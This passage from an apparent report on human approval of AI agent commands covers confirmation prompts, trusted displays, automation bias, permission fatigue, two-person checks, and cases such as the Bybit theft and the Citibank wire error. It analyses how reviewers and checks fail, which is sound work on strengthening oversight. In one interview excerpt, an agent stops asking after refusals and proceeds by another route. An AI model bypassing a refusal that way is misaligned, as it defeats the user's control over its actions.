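Zhong and colleagues propose letting the agent run the command while the file system holds back the command's changes. The user then sees which files would be added, altered, renamed or deleted, and decides whether to make the changes permanent. Even a user who doesn't understand a script can see that it would delete a folder of family photographs.

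They built a file system that works this way and tested it on 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In eight of these, the agent noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other three, the agent took the changes to be part of the task, but the system still held them for the user to reject. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) and users had to respond less often. The tests show that harmful changes reach the reviewer, but they did not measure how often a reviewer would recognise them.

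Holding back changes doesn't stop the agent from disclosing information, so the system prompts the reviewer before the agent opens sensitive files, such as those containing passwords. Emails, payments and changes on other computers also need their own approval step.

Better confirmation prompts solve only part of the problem. In 80 of the 290 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, so there was no prompt to improve. The reports are public complaints and security findings, so they can't show how often agents damage files.

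### The Bybit theft

A confirmation screen can have all the right parts and still show false information. On 21 February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, a theft the FBI attributes to North Korea (*North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack*, 2025). The money was in a cold wallet, which stores cryptocurrency offline. At least three people had to approve any transaction from it, according to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025).

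The signers approved transactions through a web page supplied by Safe{Wallet}. Attackers had broken into the computer of one of Safe{Wallet}'s developers and altered the page's code. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* adds that the altered code targeted only specific Bybit wallets, so Safe{Wallet}'s other customers would have seen nothing unusual.

The page showed the signers a routine transfer to Bybit's online wallet. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that the real transaction contained a malicious update to the smart contract, the blockchain program that controls the sending wallet. The signers approved it without checking the full details on the separate hardware device that holds the signing keys, and the attackers then emptied the wallet.

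Bybit said outside investigators had found no sign of a break-in to its own systems. The approval step had also worked as designed, since the right people had genuinely approved the transaction. But all the signers relied on the same altered page, so more signers would not have helped unless one had checked the transaction somewhere else.

### Trusted displays and payment codes

Online payments have the same problem. Suppose a customer wants to pay a landlord €500, but malicious software on the customer's computer is trying to send €5,000 to a thief. An ordinary one-time code shows only that the customer has the right phone or card. If the customer types the code into the infected computer, the software can use it for the thief's payment.

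A safer code depends on the payment itself:

code = *F*(secret key, amount, payee's account, payment number)

*F* is a function whose result nobody can predict without the secret key. As with the signed approval for an AI agent's command, the bank rejects the payment if the software reuses the code, or if it changes the amount or account after the bank issues the code.

The malicious software may instead change the payment before the bank creates the code. The bank then issues a valid code for a €5,000 payment to the thief, while the customer's computer still shows €500 to the landlord. To stop this, the customer needs to read the amount and payee on a separate device that the software doesn't control, so a text message containing only the code isn't enough.

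The Bybit attack was of this second type. The signatures were valid for the transaction the attackers had prepared, so tying approval to the exact transaction couldn't by itself have stopped the theft. The signers also needed a trusted display of what they were signing.

A trusted display should receive the actual command and translate it into plain terms itself. If the device shows only a long string of characters, most people can't tell a transfer from a change to the program that controls the wallet. If it relies on a translation from the suspect web page, that translation may be false. When the device can't interpret a command, it should show a warning and refuse to sign by default.

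The customer also needs something reliable to compare with the display. The account number in a signed lease would work, but one copied from the infected computer might already belong to the thief.

### The US test for medical software

US law has a test for whether clinicians can properly check the recommendations that software gives them, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software that passes doesn't count as a medical device, so the rules for devices don't apply to it. Failing the test doesn't make software illegal, but the FDA can then regulate it as a device.

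The test comes from the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on 13 December 2016, according to the FDA. It has four criteria:

- The software must not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces.
- It must display, analyse or print medical information.
- It must support a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It must aim to let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

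The FDA's current guidance, issued on 29 January 2026 to replace a version from 6 January, isn't binding but describes what the agency expects under the fourth criterion. The software or its labelling should state which patients it is for, what information it needs, how it reaches its recommendations and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also show the relevant facts about the individual patient and point out any missing, corrupted or unexpected data. The most important information should come first, with more detail available. Most of this would suit a confirmation screen in any field.

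The reviewer also needs enough time. The FDA holds that software for urgent, critical decisions can't meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician probably won't have time to review the basis for its recommendations. According to the National Law Review, under the 2026 guidance the FDA now considers both time pressure and the level of automation for this criterion.

In the law, "independently" describes the clinician's review, so the data being reviewed may still contain the error that misled the software. If a laboratory mixes up two patients' blood samples, the software may recommend the wrong drug. A clinician who reviews the basis for that recommendation will find a test result that supports it, because the result also comes from the wrong sample. A screen can therefore meet the FDA's criterion without showing information from an independent source.

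### Explanations and the cost of checking

People may not check a recommendation even when they can. Designers often add an explanation, hoping reviewers will notice when the reasoning is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations are useful only insofar as they let a person verify the answer, and that most don't.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat checking as a choice between costs and benefits. In a simplified form, a reviewer has reason to check when

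*q* · *B* > *k*

where *q* is the chance that the command is wrong, *B* is what the reviewer personally stands to lose by approving a wrong one, and *k* is the effort of checking. If one command in 1,000 is wrong and approving it would cost the reviewer ten hours of trouble, a check that always finds the error is worth at most 36 seconds of effort. A five-minute check might be well worth it for the company, but the reviewer has little personal reason to do it.

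Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the right exit from a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), it reduced how often they did, because following a coloured line until it hits a wall is much easier than tracing a route through a maze that size. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the explanation was easier to follow or a correct answer earned them more money.

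These explanations had an unusual advantage, because every wrong one contained a visible error. A written explanation can be fluent and consistent even when its conclusion is false. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared such explanations with source material. In the study, 162 people judged answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles, and 30% of the answers were wrong. One group received the full article, another the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third an AI-written explanation.

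Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but this hides a large difference in how they treated wrong answers. Since 30% of the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers that people accepted is

(share of all answers accepted − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6

This gives the approximate catch rates and false refusals in the table:

| What people saw | Time per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Accuracy | Catch rate | False refusals |
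|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 71.5% | 85.7% | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 64.7% | 83.1% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 86.5% | 80.8% | 40% | 2% |

People shown the explanation were the fastest and rarely rejected a correct answer, but they missed about 60% of the wrong ones. For a hazardous command, those missed errors would usually outweigh the benefits. People shown the three paragraphs saved time and still caught most errors, because they could compare the answer with the source. For answers that summarised or listed several points, people did better with the full article than with the explanation, so a screen that shows extracts should also offer the complete record.

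The comparison put explanations at a disadvantage, because Irons and colleagues had told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. A model that looked for errors might have helped more. But an agent that asks for approval has already chosen its command, so its explanation is likely to be a justification too.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that making such explanations more convincing increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. Average accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and decisions took longer.

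Easier checking can also create false confidence. In their final experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people a display with the ticks, crosses and question marks described above, linked to the agent's screenshots. Participants spotted errors in 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 with an ordinary log. Accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, too small a change to mean much with so few people. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their confidence in it was 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the display, compared with 3.6 with the log. The marks followed the agent's own reasoning, so the display showed a green tick for any requirement the agent wrongly counted as met.

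A tick should appear only when something other than the agent has done the check, and the reviewer should be able to see the result of that check.

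## Why people approve without checking, and what helps

Even a screen that makes mistakes easy to see doesn't help a reviewer who approves without reading it. People do this for several reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. A log of what the reviewer approved, when, and how quickly can help tell the causes apart.

| Cause | What happens | How it shows in the records |
|---|---|---|
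| Habituation | Attention falls as the prompt repeats | Wrong commands get through more often late in a session |
| Automation bias | The reviewer trusts the computer over other evidence | People decide worse with wrong advice than with none |
| Rarity | The reviewer expects the next command to be fine, because almost all of them are | People miss wrong commands even early on, and more often when such commands are rare |
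| Time pressure | The reviewer has no time to check | Misses increase near deadlines |
| Cost of refusing | Refusal costs the reviewer trouble, while others bear most of the harm | The reviewer looks at the evidence, has doubts and approves anyway |

### One dangerous command among many prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an experiment with the company's AI programming agent. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary permission prompt. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

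Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the time when they saw it early in a session, but about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts.

The 13.6% figure is only a rough guide to what happens in real work. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, and some may have approved the command because they correctly assumed it couldn't harm anything. They might have refused more often if their own files had been at risk. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it used the result to justify replacing most prompts with the automated check.

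The environment is less likely to explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because it was the same throughout. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the command appeared at a random point, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. If one command in 1,000 were wrong, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands.

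### Habituation

Some software developers notice habituation in themselves. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 34% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests.

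About 48% of respondents said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. These figures are self-reported, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that the share who have become less careful is higher than reported. The respondents were also volunteers, who may have stronger opinions about permissions than most developers.

People approved requests without checking them before AI agents existed. Salerno and colleagues cite research showing that people notice browser security warnings less the more often they see them. Studies of Android users likewise found that they paid little attention to permission requests and had trouble understanding them.

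Habituation during the session explains only a small part of the failures in Anthropic's experiment. If all the testers had refused at the early rate of 17%, about 179 would have stopped the command, 36 more than did, and the other 874 would still have approved it. But the testers may have already developed a habit of approving without checking in earlier work.

Users who tire of the prompts can also turn them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. As of June 2026, about 43% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets the agent use a language such as Python without asking. A Python program can delete files as easily as a shell command can, so such a rule lets the agent do almost anything without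 further approval.

### Rare dangers

Five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. One likely reason is that they didn't expect it. Other studies contained far more requests that people should have refused. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the user's request. In the invoice study by Hossain and colleagues, half of the requests broke the user's rules.

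| Study | Requests that people should have refused | Share they did refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Yan, with approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, with a plain prompt | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Anthropic | 1 per session | 14% |

People refused least often in the study where bad requests were rarest, even though Anthropic's dangerous command was worse than an unwanted lounge pass. The studies used different people and tasks, so rarity may explain only part of the difference.

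Because wrong commands are rare, it is also hard for reviewers to learn to spot them. If one command in 1,000 is wrong and a reviewer sees 20 prompts a day, a wrong one comes up about every 50 working days. A reviewer who misses it may never find out, or may hear about the damage too late to remember the prompt.

### Wrong advice from a computer

Medical researchers have tested automation bias by giving doctors wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

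The doctors who received the errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. The errors may have had a larger effect on those who read them, because only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

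This trial compared wrong advice with good advice, so part of the gap may come from good advice helping. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. According to the review, people defer to a computer more when its answer is harder to verify.

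Experience gives some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another medical review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
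|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, found that those with more experience relied less on the AI, which could lead them to ignore good advice as well as bad.

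Automation bias may be weaker in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real consultations, in which a statistical classifier could barely tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. There was therefore no sign that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments. But nobody planted errors in its output, so the trial doesn't show whether the doctors would have caught any.

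Older computer aids had similar problems. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases. In another study, false alerts from prescribing software led to more prescribing errors overall. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms are also a common reason people stop using an automated aid. A false drug alert can therefore do harm if the doctor follows it or learns from it to ignore the next one.

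Even a neutrally worded confirmation prompt has some of the same influence as medical advice, because the reviewer knows that the agent chose the command. An agent that has been right a hundred times seems likely to be right again.

### Deadlines and the cost of refusing

Time pressure makes people depend more on the computer. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, AI advice influenced pathologists' final judgements more when they were short of time. One developer, describing a job due in three hours, told Salerno and colleagues, "I'm not going to read anything." Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish.

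The person who refuses also has to put up with the delay. One interviewee said that checking defeats the point of using an agent if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". A refusal also may not prevent the action. Another interviewee refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on by a different route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route avoided what they had refused.

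The earlier formula for the cost of checking can be adapted to refusals. Let *q* be the chance that the command is wrong, *B* what the reviewer personally loses by approving a wrong command, and *R* what the reviewer personally loses by refusing a good one. Refusing is the cheaper choice for the reviewer when

*q* · *B* > (1 − *q*) · *R*, or *q* > *R* / (*R* + *B*)

Suppose a needless refusal wastes five minutes of the reviewer's time and a wrong approval causes the reviewer ten hours of trouble. The reviewer has reason to refuse only if the chance of an error is above about 1 in 120. In the online shop example, the same five minutes cost the company $5, and deleting the wrong orders costs it $2 million, so a refusal is worthwhile for the company if the chance of an error is above 1 in 400,000. A reviewer who thinks the chance is 1 in 1,000 would approve the deletion, although the company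 would much rather wait.

An employer can narrow this gap by not blaming reviewers for the delay when they refuse a command. It can also hold reviewers accountable for whether they checked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface.

### Fewer prompts

If attention falls with every prompt, asking less often should help. In the earlier online shop example, the expected loss without a prompt was $4,000, and a prompt before the deletion would save $3,600 on average, assuming the reviewer catches 90% of wrong commands. At the rates in Anthropic's experiment, the prompt would save $680 early in a session and $200 after 50 prompts. Asking less often could therefore more than triple the prompt's value, but most of the expected loss would remain.

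Yan tested two ways of reducing prompts with 113 people:

| How the assistant gets permission | Prompts per person | Unwanted actions blocked | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| A model allows some actions and asks the user about the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The user sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

When the model filtered the requests so that people saw fewer prompts, they spent about 12 seconds on each one, up from 8, but blocked no more of the unwanted actions. They may have taken longer only because the remaining requests were harder. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the test doesn't show what would happen over a working day.

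Rules that users set themselves gave the weakest protection. For each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, users could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. When prompted, they approved 67% of the unwanted actions, compared with 40% among people who were asked to approve each action individually. They also approved 24 of the 56 prompts for actions they had said beforehand the assistant should never take.

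It isn't clear why the rules made people more permissive. Choosing a rule may have made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk. People in this group saw only the actions for which they had chosen "ask", so the approval rates aren't fully comparable. Yan also added participants to the group later without random assignment, although the result was similar for the first 94 participants.

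Designers shouldn't rely on an "ask" rule to block unwanted actions. In Yan's simulation, the assistant never needed private information, so a "never" rule would have blocked every unwanted attempt to read it without hindering the task. Only 10 of 35 people chose that rule. If a task never needs a command, designers should make "never" the default for it, so that the user has no prompt to approve.

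A system can also reduce prompts by learning from earlier answers and no longer asking about actions the user always approves. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference, since the approvals may come from fatigue or a deadline. If the user has stopped reading the prompts, the system would permanently allow actions that the user approved without checking.

### Approving plans

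People seem to look more closely at plans than at individual permission prompts. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Plans come up less often, and the user can change a plan before the agent has done any work, so rejecting it wastes little effort.

The 39% figure is good evidence that people read plans and form opinions about them, but weak evidence that they notice dangers. Someone may reject a plan because they want a different design or have thought of something to add, and Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans would have caused harm.

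A sensible plan can also make people too trusting of the work that follows. In the experiments by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One participant decided the results were correct because the planning steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense. A reviewer who has approved a good plan may therefore need more encouragement to check a deletion the agent makes while carrying it out.

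### Judging before the computer does

Another remedy is to ask reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the computer's. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance on AI. People who have already committed to an answer can compare it with the recommendation, and they have a reason to look again if the two differ.

*From Tool to Teammate*, a trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), gives an idea of how much accuracy people may lose by writing down their own answers before using AI. Seventy US doctors diagnosed difficult cases with a version of GPT-4. One group could use the AI from the start, while the other wrote down its own answers first. The first group scored 85% and the second 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the first group did 8.9 percentage points better.

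Judging first added 57 seconds per case to a baseline of roughly ten and a half minutes. Among doctors who followed the instructions, it added 92 seconds. That delay would be far too long for routine file edits but reasonable for a command that could destroy a company's records.

The trial doesn't show how well this protects against wrong advice, because the AI was usually right and scored close to 90% on its own. With such a good adviser, doctors usually become less accurate by sticking to their own answers. A confirmation step exists for the rare cases in which the computer is wrong, and in those cases sticking to their own judgment would help people.

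Everett and colleagues also found signs that the doctors influenced the AI. Doctors in the second group pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently first, but in the transcripts it seemed to lean towards what the doctor had written. A gate should therefore store the reviewer's judgement where the agent can't read it. Otherwise the agent may adjust its explanation to match, and their agreement would be weak evidence that either is right.

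### Colours, ticks and new designs

Designers can also change how a prompt looks. Salerno and colleagues note that research on browser warnings found that presentation affects how people respond. But people soon get used to a new design, such as a red border, if it appears on every prompt, so a striking design works best if designers keep it for the few commands on the hazard list.

Colour may help more when it carries new information. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors trained in using AI. As in the trial in Pakistan, they judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT, and three of its recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a score and a traffic-light colour based on ratings from three other AI models.

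The doctors with these additions scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested all the additions together, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the colours, the general accuracy figure or the other models' opinions. If the other models had made the same mistake as ChatGPT, a green light could have made matters worse.

Reassuring marks can mislead people. The green ticks that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested helped people find errors faster but also increased false confidence. One participant complained that a tick made the agent seem "100% confident". Others checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere.

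### Forced delays and typed names

A forced delay keeps the "approve" button inactive for a few seconds. This prevents accidental approval when a prompt appears just as the reviewer presses a key for something else. It also gives the reviewer less reason to skip checking, since a ten-second check takes no extra time if they have to wait ten seconds anyway. But they may spend the wait on something else, such as reading email.

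More time doesn't by itself lead to better decisions. In the studies by Hossain and colleagues and by Irons and colleagues, people didn't catch the most errors with the display that took longest to read. A delay is therefore most useful when the screen shows evidence the reviewer can check in that time.

The total time a delay adds depends on how many commands it applies to. In the shop example, a ten-second delay on the three hazardous actions would add only 30 seconds.

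Requiring people to type the target's name can help them catch a command aimed at the wrong target. Someone who has to type "live-orders" before deleting a database has a chance to notice that they meant to delete the test copy. Typing the name takes a few seconds and prevents approval by a stray click. It protects less if the prompt shows the name, because the reviewer can copy it without thinking, and not at all if the reviewer's software fills it in.

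Typing the database's name wouldn't have helped with the agent that misread a column in the shop's database. The agent had selected the wrong orders in the right database, so the reviewer would have typed the correct name and approved the wrong deletion. It would be better to ask the reviewer how many orders they expect to delete. They would have to answer before seeing the agent's figure, perhaps after looking up the number of old orders in the payment company's records. If the answer is 30,000 and the command would delete 41,000, the gate can hold the deletion until someone explains the difference.

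## Adding a second checker, human or automated

How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether the two reviewers make the same mistakes. If each misses one wrong command in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, about one in a hundred can be expected to get past both. People who share a room, a screen and a training course tend to make the same mistakes, so more can be expected to get past both.

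### The two-person rule and the independent double check

Under the *two-person rule*, nobody can carry out a hazardous action alone. The US military applies it to nuclear weapons. At least two authorised people must be present, and each must know the task well enough to recognise a wrong or unauthorised step. In a missile launch centre, the key switches are too far apart for one officer to turn both at once. The rule protects well against a traitor or an accident, because a second person would have to join the plot or make the same mistake at the same time. It protects much less against a false warning that both officers believe.

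An *independent double check* is meant to catch errors of judgement. The second person works out the answer from the original information without seeing the first person's result, and then the two compare answers. A nurse makes an independent check by recalculating a dose from the prescription and the patient's weight, not by glancing at the syringe after hearing "that's five milligrams, isn't it?"

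Both arrangements also stop more good commands. If either reviewer can block a command, each wrongly refuses 1% of good ones, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will refuse about 2%.

### Why two checks rarely multiply

Nuclear engineers have had a standard way to estimate shared mistakes since 1983, when Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann completed Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, also known as NUREG/CR-1278. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that its five formulas are all versions of one:

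P(second misses, given that the first missed) = *a* + (1 − *a*) · *k*

Here *k* is the share of wrong commands that the second checker would miss if the two worked independently, and *a* is the degree of dependence between them, from 0 (the first checker's mistake has no effect on the second) to 1 (the second always repeats it). The table assumes that each checker misses 10% of wrong commands.

| Dependence | *a* | Handbook formula | Second misses what the first missed | Both miss |
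|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | *k* | 10% | 1% |
| Low | 1/20 | (1 + 19*k*)/20 | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | (1 + 6*k*)/7 | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| High | 1/2 | (1 + *k*)/2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100% | 10% |

Better training for the second checker reduces *k* but does not change *a*, which limits the benefit. At high dependence, even a perfectly trained second checker only halves the number of wrong commands that get through. At moderate dependence, such a checker reduces the number to a seventh.

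Two checks tend to be more dependent when they happen close together in time and place, and when the checkers have similar training, status and responsibilities. The kind of mistake matters too. Someone who adds a column of figures twice from top to bottom may well repeat a slip, and adding from the bottom up or waiting a day makes that less likely. Waiting does little to correct a misread instruction, because the person will probably misread it the same way again.

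*SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011), a manual for US nuclear risk analysts, attributes dependence between larger human errors to a shared mindset, a wrong picture of the situation that persists from one action to the next. New information from any source can break this mindset if it is enough to make people correct the picture. This is a reason to give the second checker different evidence, not just a second look at the same screen.

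When extra checkers stand beside the operator, the manual also requires analysts to assume at least moderate dependence for the second checker and at least high dependence for the third, unless they can give a compelling reason not to. Suppose three checkers would each miss 10% of wrong commands working alone, and the first is independent of the operator. If all three were independent, one wrong command in 1,000 would get past them. With the lowest dependence the rule allows, the rate is 0.1 × 0.229 × 0.55, or about one in 80. Whaley and colleagues limit the rule to cases where the relationship between the people matters, for example because they know and trust each other and the checker doesn't have to fill in a form.

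Engineers shouldn't rely much on the exact numbers. According to Yang and Park, the handbook's values for *a* had no documented technical basis, and the handbook recommended revising them when data became available. More than forty years later, engineers still use them. Yang and Park began replacing them with data from student operators on a reactor simulator. In one pair of tasks, five of 15 students failed the first task and one of those five also failed the second, which gives an *a* of about 20%. Across eight pairs, the estimates ranged from 20% to 100%. These estimates are rough because each rests on one or two students failing both tasks. Every pair had at least one such student, which probably pushes the estimates up. The data also describe one person doing two tasks in a row, not a second person checking the first.

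### Hard cases are hard for everyone

Two checkers can make the same mistakes even if they never meet. Suppose half of all wrong commands are easy to spot, so that any checker misses only 2% of them, and the other half are hard, so that any checker misses 18%. Each checker then misses 10% on average. But the share that both miss is

(0.02² + 0.18²) / 2 = 1.64%

compared with the 1% that multiplication predicts. The commands that the first checker misses are mostly hard ones, and the second checker finds them hard too.

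Two checkers can miss fewer commands than multiplying their overall miss rates would predict if the commands that are hard for one are easy for the other. In the same example, both would then miss only 0.02 × 0.18, or 0.36%. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, who studied combinations of methods for finding software faults, came to a similar view that the value of a combination depends on how good each method is and on the dependence between them. Adding a weaker checker that misses different commands can therefore help more than adding a second copy of the best one.

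These calculations don't account for people checking less carefully because someone else is also looking, which would raise *k*. If *k* rises from 10% to 30%, then at moderate dependence the two checkers together miss 12% of wrong commands, more than the 10% that one careful reviewer would miss alone.

### Double checks of medicines

Hospitals have relied on double checks for decades, especially for children's doses and dangerous drugs, but the evidence that they work is weaker than their popularity suggests.

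*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2021) is an observational study of 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in an Australian children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of these doses, and nurses nearly always did one, but only 36 of the checks were independent. In 3,296 cases, the first nurse gave the second information that could influence the result, such as the dose the first nurse had worked out. The error rate for doses given with a required double check was not clearly lower than for doses given without a full double check.

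When a double check was optional and nurses chose to do one, errors were less common. The check itself may not explain the whole difference, because nurses may have asked for help when something looked odd, or the more careful nurses may have asked more often. Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses. Nurses almost never followed the procedure as written, and the study's 36 independent checks are too few to show whether it would work if they did.

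A simulation had more hopeful results. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors* (Douglass et al., 2018), 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses prepared drugs for a simulated patient, with planted errors. Nurses who checked alone caught a wrong weight-based dose 9% of the time, against 33% for those with a double check. For a wrong vial, the figures were 54% and 100%. Two nurses catching errors independently at the solo rates would together catch about 17% of the wrong doses and 79% of the wrong vials. The pairs did at least that well, though with so few of them, part of the result could be luck. Even with the double check, nurses missed two thirds of the wrong doses, an error the second nurse can find only by redoing the calculation.

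### Citibank, August 2020

On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. It sent them nearly $900 million of its own money, after three people had approved the payment.

Judge Jesse Furman's 2021 opinion in the resulting lawsuit, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*, describes how the mistake happened. Citibank's loan software could make the interest payment only if staff entered it as though Revlon were paying off the whole loan. Staff then had to divert the principal (the loan itself) to an internal account to keep it in the bank. This meant changing three fields on the screen, named "front", "fund" and "principal". The contractor who entered the payment changed only the "principal" field. A second contractor checked the entry, and a senior Citibank manager gave final approval. All three people believed that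 this change was enough, contrary to the bank's manual.

In the handbook's terms, this was complete dependence. Each man could look at the screen with full attention and still find what he expected, so a fourth approver with the same belief would have added no protection.

The software also displayed a warning that money would leave the bank and asked whether to continue. But the interest was supposed to leave the bank, and the warning didn't give the amount, so it was consistent with both the intended payment and the actual one. A prompt with "$894 million will leave the bank" would have been hard to reconcile with an interest payment of $7.8 million. It would have been better still for the approver to enter the expected total before seeing the software's figure, as with the deleted orders in the online shop.

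The bank found the mistake the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned it, but others kept about $500 million, and Furman ruled that they could. An appeals court reversed the ruling in September 2022. According to Law360's *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win In $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (2022), the judges reasoned that the debt wasn't yet due and that such a surprising repayment should have alerted the lenders to a mistake. So the lenders, who had never seen the bank's software, had better grounds for doubt than its three approvers because they were looking at the amount.

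### Hawaii, January 2018

On 13 January 2018, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent people across the state a false alert that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US communications, investigated the agency.

A supervisor on the night shift had started an unannounced drill while the day shift was taking over. NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert* adds that because of a miscommunication, the day supervisor wasn't in the right place to oversee it. The night supervisor played a recording over the phone that included the word "exercise" but also the sentence "This is not a drill". One officer missed the word "exercise" and thought the attack was real. When the alert software prompted for confirmation, the officer clicked yes.

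That confirmation prompt was useless here because the officer meant to send the alert. It could have stopped a slip, such as choosing the wrong item on a menu, which is how early news reports described the event. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error* reports that investigators concluded that the officer believed the threat was real, and that before that morning the agency required no confirmation from a second officer.

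A second officer would probably have helped because, unlike at Citibank, the mistaken belief wasn't shared. One officer had misheard the recording, and the FCC's preliminary report noted that others in the room had heard it too and understood that it was an exercise.

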